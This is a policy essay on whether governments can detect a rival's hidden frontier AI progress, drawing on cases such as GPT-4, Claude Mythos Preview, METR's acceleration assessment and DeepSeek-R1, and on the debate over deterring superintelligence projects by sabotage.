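Scher and Thiergart give the example of 20 sites with 5,000 H100s each, which together could do the work of one site with 100,000. Each would need about 6 MW, below the size at which satellites have reliably detected data centres. If chips became 1.6 times as energy-efficient each year, each site would need only about 1.5 MW after three years. Scher and Thiergart suggest a state would accept this arrangement even if it cost, say, 30% more than a single site.

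Their evidence, from 2024, supports this only in part. Google had trained Gemini across several data centres, but it used its own fast network and had no need to hide. Researchers had shown, mainly at a small scale, that training could work with much less communication. Since then, the largest single sites have kept growing, which suggests that developers still find it convenient to keep their chips together. But developers who expect no inspection have little reason to spread their chips out, so their choices are weak evidence of what a secretive state could manage.

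Dispersal also gives observers more chances to find a site. If each of the 20 sites had an independent 10% chance of discovery, the chance of somebody finding at least one would be about 88%. The sites would probably share a design and a builder, so the chances would not be independent. An observer who found one would also see only a small data centre with 5,000 chips, which could easily belong to a university or an ordinary company. To recognise it as part of a large project, the observer would have to connect it with the others, perhaps through purchases or network traffic.

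The methods therefore differ in how well they cope with dispersal:

| Method | One large site | Many small sites | What the observer needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Usually work above about 10 MW if nobody hides the site | Mostly fail | No permission |
| Electricity records | Narrow the search | Mostly fail | Records from the power company |
| Sales and customs records | Show how many chips may be missing | Work about as well as for one site | Reliable records of sales and resales |
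| Tracking from the factory | Should work | Should work | Cooperation from chipmakers and governments |
| Inside sources | May work | May work | Someone who knows and is willing to talk |

Baker and colleagues expect whistleblowers and checks on the custody of chips to remain useful even when training is widely dispersed. Large AI projects have involved many people. Baker and colleagues count 287 contributors named in OpenAI's report on GPT-4 and 1,254 in Google's report on Gemini. These lists leave out most of the people who build and maintain data centres.

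AI may reduce the number of researchers who could reveal a project, because a small team could direct agents that do the work of hundreds. Electricians and builders who worked on the data centres could still tell a government where the chips were, but probably not what the model could do.

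## Models kept inside the laboratory, from GPT-4 to Claude Mythos Preview

AI developers have disclosed several advances that they first kept to themselves, so researchers can check what outsiders could have seen in the meantime. These cases probably make outside detection look easier than it is. Most of the advances were in products that the companies meant to sell, and partners and customers who learn about a product before its release may tell others. The cases also exclude any advance that a developer never disclosed.

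### Two early cases at OpenAI

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, according to its safety document for the model, and announced it on 14 March 2023. ChatGPT, which made the company famous in late 2022, was then running on an older model. Rumours about GPT-4 were common by then, but Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, publicly dismissed a widely shared chart that gave it 100 trillion weights. People already expected a successor to GPT-3, so rumours that one existed added little information.

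In February 2023 Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, added GPT-4 to its Bing search engine without naming it, describing it only as a next-generation model more powerful than ChatGPT. Anyone who compared the two could have measured part of the improvement, but the model was already about six months old.

OpenAI's next hidden gain was in reasoning models, which work through a problem in many steps before answering. On 22 November 2023, days after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, Reuters reported that researchers had warned the board about a discovery in a letter. Some staff thought a project called Q* might be a breakthrough, although it reportedly solved only school-level mathematics. Reuters had not seen the letter, and The Verge reported that the board never received such a letter.

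Later press reports connected Q* with a project called Strawberry, which OpenAI released as o1 in September 2024. The Information had reported in August that OpenAI had shown Strawberry to American national security officials. If that is right, the officials saw it shortly before its public release, but many months after the press first reported on Q*.

A specialist could have guessed the direction of this work without the leak, because OpenAI had published research in May 2023 on rewarding a model for each correct step in a mathematical solution. Neither the paper nor the leak showed how much further the company had got by November. Some readers nevertheless took the leak to mean that OpenAI was close to human-level AI.

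### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, according to the company's *System Card* (2026). Anthropic updated its safety policy the same day. Under the updated policy, its public risk reports had to cover an internal model only if Anthropic judged that the model could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models.

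In March, Anthropic asked 130 employees on its research teams how much the new model helped them. The median respondent reported producing about four times as much as they would have without any AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which describes the poll, treats the figure as somewhat too high. A government would still have learned more from it than from any outside sign available that month, but Anthropic published it only after announcing the model.

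The public learned of the model by accident on 26 March, when Fortune (2026) revealed its existence after reviewing documents in a publicly searchable data store. *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had left close to 3,000 files there. One was a draft blog post warning of unprecedented cybersecurity risks, according to a second Fortune article (2026). The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) describes two versions of the post, identical except that one called the model Mythos and the other Capybara.

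Anthropic confirmed that the model existed and that some customers were already testing it. These customers knew about it before the press did, but nothing they said or did seems to have alerted the public. Anthropic officially announced the model twelve days after the leak and gave access only to selected organisations, which were to use it to secure their software.

| | GPT-4 | OpenAI's reasoning models | Claude Mythos Preview |
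|---|---|---|---|
| Existed internally | August 2022 | By November 2023, if Q* was an early version | By 24 February 2026 |
| First public sign | Rumours in 2022, then Bing in February 2023 | Reuters report, 22 November 2023 | Leaked drafts, 26 March 2026 |
| A government knew | By the announcement at the latest | By August 2024, according to The Information | By the leak at the latest |
| Developer's announcement | 14 March 2023 | 12 September 2024 | 7 April 2026 |

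The Mythos drafts came out by mistake, without anyone inside Anthropic betraying a secret. Even so, they resemble the papers that Alsos found in Strasbourg more than the gap Flerov noticed in the journals, because insiders wrote them and they described the work directly. A foreign intelligence service that routinely searched for badly secured files might have found them before Fortune did. Five days after the first leak, Nolan reported that Anthropic had also accidentally released the source code of its coding tool, Claude Code. Such mistakes can be very valuable to observers, but a government cannot count on them, and their absence at another company is not evidence that it has nothing to hide.

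In the drafts, Anthropic was also describing its own product, so outsiders had reason to wonder whether the gain was as large as the company believed. In June, Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend, but the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. Anthropic reported that the model had found more than ten thousand serious flaws in its first weeks with the selected organisations, but that number does not show how many an older model would have found with the same effort.

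An analyst extending the public trend in February would therefore have expected a model this good at exploiting flaws around the autumn. The leak was a good reason to move that estimate earlier, but how much earlier became clear only with later testing.

### A faster rate of progress

A company may produce one unusually good model by training a bigger one than usual and then return to its old pace, so a single such model does not show that its research has sped up. A lasting increase in the pace matters more to a government, because it makes the government's estimates of when dangerous abilities will arrive steadily more wrong. It is also harder to see, because no single model has to look surprising.

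METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of this question. Chan and Huamani note in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) that such details had previously come mainly from the companies. METR's staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR held about fifteen interviews, studied internal data and took no payment except free use of Anthropic's models.

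They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The main published evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

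The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from every developer. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than those of its competitors. If the second explanation is right, the industry-wide figure would be a poor guide to Anthropic's own progress.

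METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace had exactly doubled, Anthropic would have been only about 1.2 times as fast as before without the extra help from AI. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. A government watching Anthropic's data centres would therefore have missed its cause.

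Readers cannot check much of this. METR was free to give its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could say where redactions affected its findings, and it listed the important kinds of evidence it could not discuss. Anthropic's reason is plausible, because a rival laboratory would want the same details that a sceptical government would need to check the conclusion, but the redactions also leave the company in control of the public evidence.

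Access to the data did not remove the uncertainty either. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine them. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR's researchers also did not try the unreleased models. An outsider with satellite photographs and job advertisements could hardly expect to do better than people who had seen the internal scores and talked to the staff.

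### What the companies disclosed

Anthropic's own reports had given outsiders a less clear picture. Its February 2026 risk report relied heavily on non-public evidence, including a staff survey and internal checks for signs of acceleration, as described in METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. In May, METR (2026) judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the survey was small and its questions were too coarse.

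In the public version of its next risk report, released in August, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it at less than double. Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but also found a factor above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report. Both versions were defensible, but a reader of the public one would have had little idea how close the estimate was to two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

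On 10 November, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic amended the document it had filed with American regulators to sell shares to the public. The amended filing disclosed that the company had met the threshold in its safety policy for AI-accelerated progress. Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and on "what we expect from future models", not on what it had observed from current ones. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR had already concluded from the assessment that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold. The admission was new, but careful readers of METR's work had probably expected it.

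Securities filings have an advantage over blog posts because investors can sue over false or misleading statements in them, which gives a company's lawyers a strong reason to check each sentence. Foreign governments can also read them without asking the company for anything. But a state laboratory would not file one, and a company with no plan to sell shares to the public may never do so. Filings also cover what matters to investors, which may not include the details a security agency needs.

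On 18 November, OpenAI chose to publish figures about its research in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. It estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Outsiders can give public models similar tasks, but they cannot see which tasks OpenAI's researchers assign or how often its agents fail.

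In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the company's internal index of capabilities had risen steadily, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Google attributed the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more compute and organisational investment. But in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the company, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains.

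These statements are hard to reconcile. The pace may have changed between them, or Kavukcuoglu may have been counting help that had not yet affected the index. Outsiders do not have the data to decide. But Google's case shows that the share of code written by AI, a popular indicator, is a weak sign of faster progress. AI was writing most of Google's production code when the company reported no speed-up, and it was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic was adding in May. Analysts should therefore expect a high share at a leading laboratory whether or not its progress has accelerated.

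### Who holds the evidence

Toner and colleagues divide the possible signs of automated AI research into three groups. The first two are tests of broad abilities, such as completing long tasks, and tests of the skills AI research requires. They arrange those skills on a ladder, from engineering and running experiments up to proposing ideas and directing whole research programmes. When they wrote their report, they knew of no tests for the top two rungs. Tests can give early warning because a model usually has an ability before a company uses it fully.

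The third group consists of signs of what is happening inside a company. These show real use, not performance in a test, but they often appear later, and the company holds almost all of them:

| Indicator | Who can measure it | What outsiders had by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Test scores of public models | Anyone with access to the models | Several public indexes |
| Test scores of internal models | The developer | METR's summary for Anthropic |
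| Size of the tasks given to AI | The developer | OpenAI's success rates |
| Gap between internal and public models | The developer | A few dates, such as the one for Mythos Preview |
| Improvement in training methods | The developer | Partial evidence from OpenAI's and Anthropic's loss curves |
| Division of compute | The developer | A snapshot from Anthropic |
| Researchers' impressions | The developer's staff | Company surveys and public remarks |

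Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, and a lower loss is better. OpenAI published its loss trend in November, and Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He points out that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to solve scientific problems and write code. A company could make a large advance in that stage without any change in the published trend.

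Anthropic published the snapshot of its compute with measurements of how much of its AI research AI performs and how well people oversee its agents. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* states that the world cannot see what happens inside the laboratories. A compute breakdown of this kind would remove much of the guesswork for an analyst trying to subtract a company's public services from its total compute, if the company reported it honestly.

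Toner and colleagues give several reasons why voluntary disclosure is patchy. Companies have little incentive to spend money collecting the data, some of which is commercially sensitive, and they may select figures that attract investors. Anthropic published much of its evidence in the months before it planned to sell shares. The timing is a reason to read that evidence carefully, although claiming that AI is speeding up its own development could also bring unwelcome regulation.

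At the time, the European Union's code of practice and California's transparency law required some disclosure about frontier AI but did little to reveal these indicators. The European rules might also not apply to models that a company uses only outside the Union. AI Frontiers proposed that the American government require companies to report on their most capable internal systems, and that it extend its voluntary testing to earlier stages of development.

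### What an outsider could have worked out

Outside indicators did not provide the first strong evidence of any of these gains. People who talked to reporters revealed Q*, and Anthropic revealed Mythos Preview through carelessness. OpenAI confirmed GPT-4 after months of rumours and a disguised appearance in Bing. The doubling of Anthropic's pace became known because the company published its own estimates and gave METR access. Similarly, the public learned of the December cryptographic findings only after the companies had told the government.

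The faster pace was partly visible in public data. Anthropic notes that the length of the tasks models can reliably complete had been doubling about every four months, compared with every seven before. Anyone can follow that trend for released models. But Mowshowitz observes that someone looking only at public models could still argue that Mythos Preview was a single jump and that the rate had otherwise not changed. That argument failed once Anthropic's internal models were added to the graph.

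Public scores can eventually show that progress has accelerated. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, and dated the change to April 2024, roughly when reasoning models were emerging. Its data included a model from November 2025, about nineteen months after the change. METR's comparison period began in March 2024, so the doubling it found at Anthropic came on top of most of this earlier acceleration.

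Revenue is another public indicator, but it is easy to misread. Todd calculated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing about three- or fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so total growth would speed up as Anthropic's share increased, even if neither company's growth rate rose.

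Suppose one company earns $90 million and grows 3.5-fold every year, while another earns $10 million and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows about 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third. An analyst who saw only the total might infer a breakthrough that had not happened. Todd left open whether Anthropic could keep up its pace once it made up most of the total.

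Informed people underestimated the change. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Mowshowitz was less surprised because people inside the companies had publicly warned that progress was fast. Anthropic's safety document for Claude Opus 5.5 gave an estimate of at least 1.5 six weeks before METR's assessment. Insiders' warnings were a good guide in this case, but someone who listened mainly to Google in October would have reached a different conclusion.

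Even a careful outsider would usually be late to notice that a company's progress had sped up. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company's models normally gain one point a month on an index, that individual scores vary around the trend with a standard deviation of three points, and that the company releases each model two months after its staff start using it. If the pace doubles, a model that staff receive three months later will be three points above the old trend, which could easily be chance. A model they receive after six months will be six points above it, or two standard deviations, but the public won't get that model until two months later. By then the company will have gained sixteen points instead of eight.

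## DeepSeek-R1 and the dispute over watching a rival state's AI

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that it said could compete with the best Western ones. FDD's *‘AI’s Sputnik Moment’* (2025) reports that DeepSeek also claimed to have used far less money and computing power than its American rivals. The investor Marc Andreessen compared the release to the Soviet Union's launch of the first satellite. A week later the American chipmaker Nvidia lost $589 billion in market value, according to Mok's *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*. President Trump called DeepSeek a "wake-up call", as Goldstein and Salib (2025) note in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*.

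DeepSeek had kept very little of this work secret, so the case shows how well outsiders interpreted the available evidence.

### What DeepSeek had made public

| Date | Public sign | What an analyst could infer |
|---|---|---|
| By 2022 | High-Flyer, the hedge fund that owns DeepSeek, had bought about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips | Its owner could train large models |
| 2023 | Chinese newspapers and websites profiled the new company and its aim of building human-level AI | It was ambitious |
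| May 2024 | DeepSeek published a paper on its V2 model, with a design that reduced memory use and training costs | It could do original research on efficiency |
| 20 November 2024 | It released a preview of a reasoning model, ten weeks after OpenAI's first | It had found a way to train such models |
| 26 December 2024 | It published a paper on V3, the model on which it built R1 | Specialists could check how it had saved compute |

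DeepSeek also discussed its recruitment openly. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told Chinese journalists that the V2 team consisted mainly of recent graduates and doctoral students from Chinese universities. An analyst watching for famous scientists to return from abroad would have seen nothing unusual.

The Cipher Brief's *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'*, an opinion article, adds other clues, including a large new office and generous computing subsidies in Hangzhou, where DeepSeek has its headquarters. The likelihood ratio of such clues was close to 1, even though they look like warnings in hindsight, because plenty of Chinese AI companies had new offices and local subsidies and most never built anything like R1. The V2 paper and the November preview were much better evidence because few companies could have produced either. Anyone could also try the preview on DeepSeek's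 website and compare it with OpenAI's model.

### Who noticed, and who was surprised

Some people had noticed DeepSeek before R1, including the research firm SemiAnalysis, which had written about it several times. The Cipher Brief also cites reports that some Pentagon employees had used DeepSeek's chatbot by the autumn of 2024, though this is weak evidence that anyone had assessed what the company could do.

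Senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations said DeepSeek-R1 surprised them, as did many leading American developers. The Cipher Brief infers that intelligence agencies had not gone beyond initial research to give a warning. This is plausible, but most of the agencies' work is classified, and one may have written a warning that nobody senior read. Some later articles that mention an intelligence failure rely on this inference, so they don't add independent evidence.

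Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a Washington research group, told a House subcommittee in April 2025 that DeepSeek's research was public and that people knew it relied on American chips. DeepSeek's impact still surprised officials. In *Written Testimony of Tim Fist*, he compared this with their surprise in 2023, when Huawei released a phone with an advanced Chinese-made chip. He thought the government lacked people who could quickly assess foreign models, so it had at first relied on DeepSeek's own account of R1.

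The public evidence therefore suggests that the main failure was interpretation, and expectations probably made it worse. An official who assumed that export controls would keep Chinese developers far behind had little reason to read the V2 paper closely. Mike Kuiken, a member of a congressional commission on China, told The Washington Times (2025) that engineers under such restrictions would naturally look for other ways to make progress.

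### What R1 really cost

Many people then made the opposite mistake and concluded that a small Chinese company had matched American laboratories for about $6 million. That figure came from the V3 paper. DeepSeek had used 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, a version made for the Chinese market, for a total of 2.788 million chip-hours. It valued each hour at $2:

2.788 million × $2 ≈ $5.6 million

This was the notional rental cost of V3's final training run, and DeepSeek stated that it excluded earlier research and experiments. Buying the chips would have cost about $61 million, assuming $30,000 each. Soon after R1's release, SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had access to about 50,000 chips of the same generation, over twenty times as many as the V3 run used. DeepSeek has not confirmed that estimate. In September 2025, DeepSeek reported that the additional training that turned V3 into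 R1 cost $294,000, but this figure also excluded most of the work that had made the training possible.

Two allegations could raise the true cost further. White House adviser David Sacks said DeepSeek might have used distillation, training a model on another model's answers, according to The Cipher Brief's *China's DeepSeek Breakthrough and What It Means for National Security*. If so, OpenAI had in effect paid for part of the research. Later in 2025, an American official told Reuters that DeepSeek had tried to get restricted chips through shell companies in Southeast Asia, according to OODA Loop's *DeepSeek aids China’s military and evaded export controls, US official says*. Neither allegation shows how much help DeepSeek received.

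DeepSeek was also further behind than the reaction suggested. Fist judged V3 roughly equal to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had reportedly finished training about eight months earlier, and estimated that V3's chip costs were about a tenth of those for comparable American models. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, eight months of progress would roughly halve the cost, so DeepSeek seems to have done better than the trend, unless the costs were not comparable.

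The Hoover Institution counts a new technology as a strategic surprise only if leaders did not expect it and it changes the balance of power. R1 met the first condition but probably not the second. More than a year later, Chinese open models still trailed the best American ones by about three to seven months, according to estimates in The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*. Those estimates cover only released models, and Carlos Perez, a security specialist quoted in the article, warned that outsiders have limited knowledge of the models China keeps private.

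### Deterrence by sabotage

Misreading a rival state could start a war, a graver risk than the money investors lose by misreading a commercial rival. In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI. They argued that a state would try to disable a rival's project if it expected the project to give that rival sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly everything.

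They called this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power can retaliate after an attack. Under MAIM a state would act before its rival succeeded, starting with covert sabotage or cyberattacks and striking data centres if those failed. If both sides expected this, neither would race for superintelligence. For this to work, each has to recognise a dangerous project while there is still time to stop it.

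Jason Ross Arnold questioned whether states could observe a rival's AI progress in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025). He first objects that chips and data centres are poor measures of progress, because better algorithms, model designs and ways of learning from data matter too. R1 is his main example. DeepSeek's numbers support him, since 2,048 chips would draw less than 3 megawatts, well below the size at which satellites have reliably found data centres. But a small training run for a model eight months behind the leaders does not show that anyone could build superintelligence on so few chips.

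Arnold's second objection is that a laboratory might make a breakthrough and use it before its rival understood what had happened. His third is that the work is spread across many laboratories and sites. He counts at least a dozen laboratories developing frontier models in the United States. China's open models make part of its progress easier to follow, but he thinks its laboratories are harder to infiltrate than American ones.

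His fourth objection is that monitoring could itself cause a crisis. A spy who learns enough to judge a laboratory's progress can also steal its methods, so the target may not believe that its rival only wants reassurance. Both states would also have reason to hide their work, and a state that feared sabotage would want to look less advanced than it was. They might spread false reports or take measures such as China's reported travel limits on AI specialists.

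### Drawing a line

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about the dangers of superintelligence, reached a related problem in its study of deterrence. Its *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis, lists seven conditions for successful deterrence, one of which is that the state making the threat can tell when its rival has crossed the line. Hendrycks had suggested drawing that line at the point where thousands of AIs do fully automated AI research.

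Abecassis doubted that a foreign government could recognise that point. Automation increases gradually, so a developer can keep taking small steps, none of which justifies an attack. A model built to write ordinary software may also become better at AI research, and even its developers cannot predict how much better. OpenAI's figures support this concern. Its agents' success rate on some research tasks doubled during 2026, but the increase did not mark an obvious point at which research became automated.

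Abecassis also found the proposal circular. A state would use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, but it would need inspections to know when to carry out the threat. It could instead threaten unrelated targets until its rival let inspectors in, which would be much more dangerous.

He preferred earlier limits, on making advanced chips or concentrating them in data centres. These would be easier to check, leave more time to respond and help governments detect more of the dangerous projects, but they would also cover far more harmless activity. Treating every large group of chips as a violation may be acceptable under an agreement that both states have signed, but it would be reckless for one state to bomb another on that basis.

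Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND doubted that the threat was credible even if intelligence were better. Mazarr summarises their case in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. They argued that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without nuclear weapons. The state that reached superintelligence first might also be able to prevent the attack. Because nobody would know exactly when the danger had arrived, each side would watch the other with growing suspicion and might strike by mistake.

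### The reply

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, accepted that poor information makes conflict more likely, but argued that this was no reason to reject their proposal. States will spy on rival AI projects and consider disabling them whether or not anyone adopts MAIM as a policy, so a race without agreed warnings and inspections would be more dangerous than one with them. Critics who point to the risk of error have to explain why their own alternative would produce fewer errors.

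This is a strong reply to Arnold because all four of his difficulties would exist without MAIM. It is weaker against the RAND critique. Governments may be tempted to attack even without such a doctrine, but announcing one publicly could make them prepare more thoroughly and be less willing to wait.

Hendrycks and Khoja also argued that deterrence does not need a precise line. The United States has never specified which cyberattack on its infrastructure would bring nuclear retaliation, and no country has taken down the American power grid. Small acts of sabotage could show a rival that it was nearing a limit, and the rival's response would reveal something about its intentions. But the power grid is a weak example because everyone would notice a national blackout, and a government can more safely leave its response vague when it can easily see what the other side has done.

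They cited forecasts that automated research would take months or years to produce superintelligence. A foreign government might have enough time to act if it takes years, but a few months could easily be too short. METR needed eleven weeks to assess Anthropic's pace of progress, even with the company's cooperation. A hostile intelligence service would first have to find evidence, then persuade political leaders to act on it.

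Their best evidence that rivals can see each other's work is that most AI laboratories have weak security and frontier training needs large buildings that give off a lot of heat. That visibility may not last. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that better surveillance could make covert sabotage increasingly difficult. If frontier projects also became resistant to cyberattack, a state that wanted to stop a rival would have only missile strikes left, and would have to choose between doing nothing and starting a war.

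### The argument after September 2025

Later writers have mostly disagreed about how sudden the danger would be. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and unevenly across fields, so there may never be a single moment that justifies an attack. He proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, keep investing in AI and prepare their societies for accidents and misuse. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also rely on making the American AI industry more resilient instead of threatening China's.

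Mazarr wants the best possible intelligence on Chinese AI, but he also suggests hiding and dispersing American AI facilities. If China did the same, both countries would know less about each other's AI. Mazarr could reasonably answer that mistakes matter less when neither side is threatening to attack, though this depends on each believing the other's promise not to attack.

Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, reviewed the dispute and estimated how likely sabotage, or the threat of it, was to slow American development by at least six months. He gave a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If so, he thought it 60% likely that China would carry out effective sabotage, and then 60% likely that the United States would back down:

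0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25

These are one researcher's judgements, but they show where better evidence would help. Delaney notes that China could follow American progress accurately and still fail to predict what it would lead to. He also points out that a government that wanted MAIM to work might avoid the highest level of security for its laboratories so that rivals could see their work, although this would also make theft easier.

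Others doubt that states would attack. Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash of RAND, in *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, judged such a war unlikely. They thought a state was more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on advanced AI than to prevent one. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, cited the sabotage proposal as an example of hype about military AI.

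In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung found it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war over a nuclear-armed rival's apparently harmless research. They thought war would become more likely if one side could clearly see the other's AI rapidly improving itself. This complicates the case for transparency, because better information would prevent some mistaken attacks but could also give a frightened government the proof it needed to attack deliberately.

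### The cost of each mistake

Arnold gives a hypothetical example of a false positive. American analysts see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is racing ahead, when it is preparing a national cloud-computing service. The United States sabotages the data centres, and China retaliates. The Allies similarly misread German orders for heavy water, but they were already at war with Germany.

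In his example of a false negative, American agencies miss a powerful new model design. China reaches superintelligence first, and the United States understands what has happened too late to respond effectively.

A country that watches many sites will probably make some mistakes even if its methods are good. Suppose it monitors 100 large data centres and has a 1% chance each year of wrongly judging each one dangerous. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is about 63%. A false alarm would be a minor nuisance if it led only to another satellite photograph, but it would be intolerable if it led to a missile strike.

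The simple rule for raising an alert compared the harm of missing a breakthrough with the harm of a false alarm. Deciding whether to attack requires a fuller calculation, because an attack can start a war even if the analyst is right. It may also fail to stop the project. Abecassis had not seen sabotage do more than slow AI development in the war games he knew of. The lowest probability of a dangerous breakthrough at which an action is worthwhile is therefore:

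threshold = cost of acting ÷ (harm of the breakthrough × share of the harm the action would prevent)

The units and percentages in this example are invented. Suppose a dangerous breakthrough would do 1,000 units of harm:

| Response | Cost of acting | Share of harm prevented | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inquiry | 1 | 10% | 1% |
| Diplomacy | 20 | 20% | 10% |
| Force | 300 | 40% | 75% |

If an attack would prevent only 25% of the harm, it would save 250 units at a cost of 300, making it a mistake even if the government were certain that the breakthrough existed. A government therefore needs evidence that an attack would work, as well as intelligence about the rival's model.

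The threshold for using force depends just as much on the assumed harm. If a breakthrough would do 10,000 units of harm and the other figures stayed the same, the threshold would fall from 75% to 7.5%. Leaders who believe that losing the race means national destruction may therefore attack on very weak evidence, and their rivals know this and have reason to fear them. Much of the dispute over MAIM is about whether such beliefs are reasonable, which satellite images cannot show.

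### Evidence before inquiry, diplomacy and force

Suppose a government initially sees a 2% chance that a foreign laboratory has made a dangerous breakthrough. In this example, that is already enough to justify a modest inquiry. DeepSeek's November 2024 preview was a good reason to look more closely at the company, and a specialist could have tested the preview in perhaps a few days. Fist suggested a permanent government team that would use published research, code and other indirect signs to predict what unreleased foreign models can do.

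The government would need evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of about 5.4 to reach the 10% threshold for diplomacy. Two independent signs with a ratio of 3 each would be enough. Before approaching the other state, the government should check ordinary explanations, such as a new cloud service or a product launch. It could then ask privately for an explanation, offer information about its own work or propose a visit to a particular site. A refusal to answer would be only weak evidence of a breakthrough, because states protect harmless secrets too.

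The 75% threshold for force requires a combined ratio of 147. Four independent signs, each with a ratio of 3, would raise the probability to only about 62%, so the government would need five. Outside indicators are rarely that independent, because one decision to build a data centre can explain the chip orders, the construction and the electricity demand.

Before using force, a government should therefore have direct evidence of what the project can do and how soon it could become dangerous. That probably means documents or tests of the model, confirmed by an independent source. The government would also need good reason to think that an attack would work and that waiting for more evidence would be worse than attacking.

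Nuclear tests gave governments unusually clear evidence. An essay for West Point's Modern War Institute describes how British and American aircraft collected radioactive traces of the first Soviet atomic test on paper filters. Some senior American officials still doubted that the Soviet Union had a bomb until they saw more intelligence. Its author expects no equivalent physical trace when someone first runs a superintelligent system.

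States that wait for conclusive proof could therefore act too late, but lowering the threshold for force would make mistaken attacks more likely. States can partly avoid this choice by arranging inspections before a crisis, while it is still easy to ask for an explanation. Delaney recommends research on verification whether or not one favours MAIM, and Hendrycks and Khoja also want inspections to supplement spying. They think states won't accept inspections without the threat of sabotage, whereas Mazarr would start with promises not to attack.
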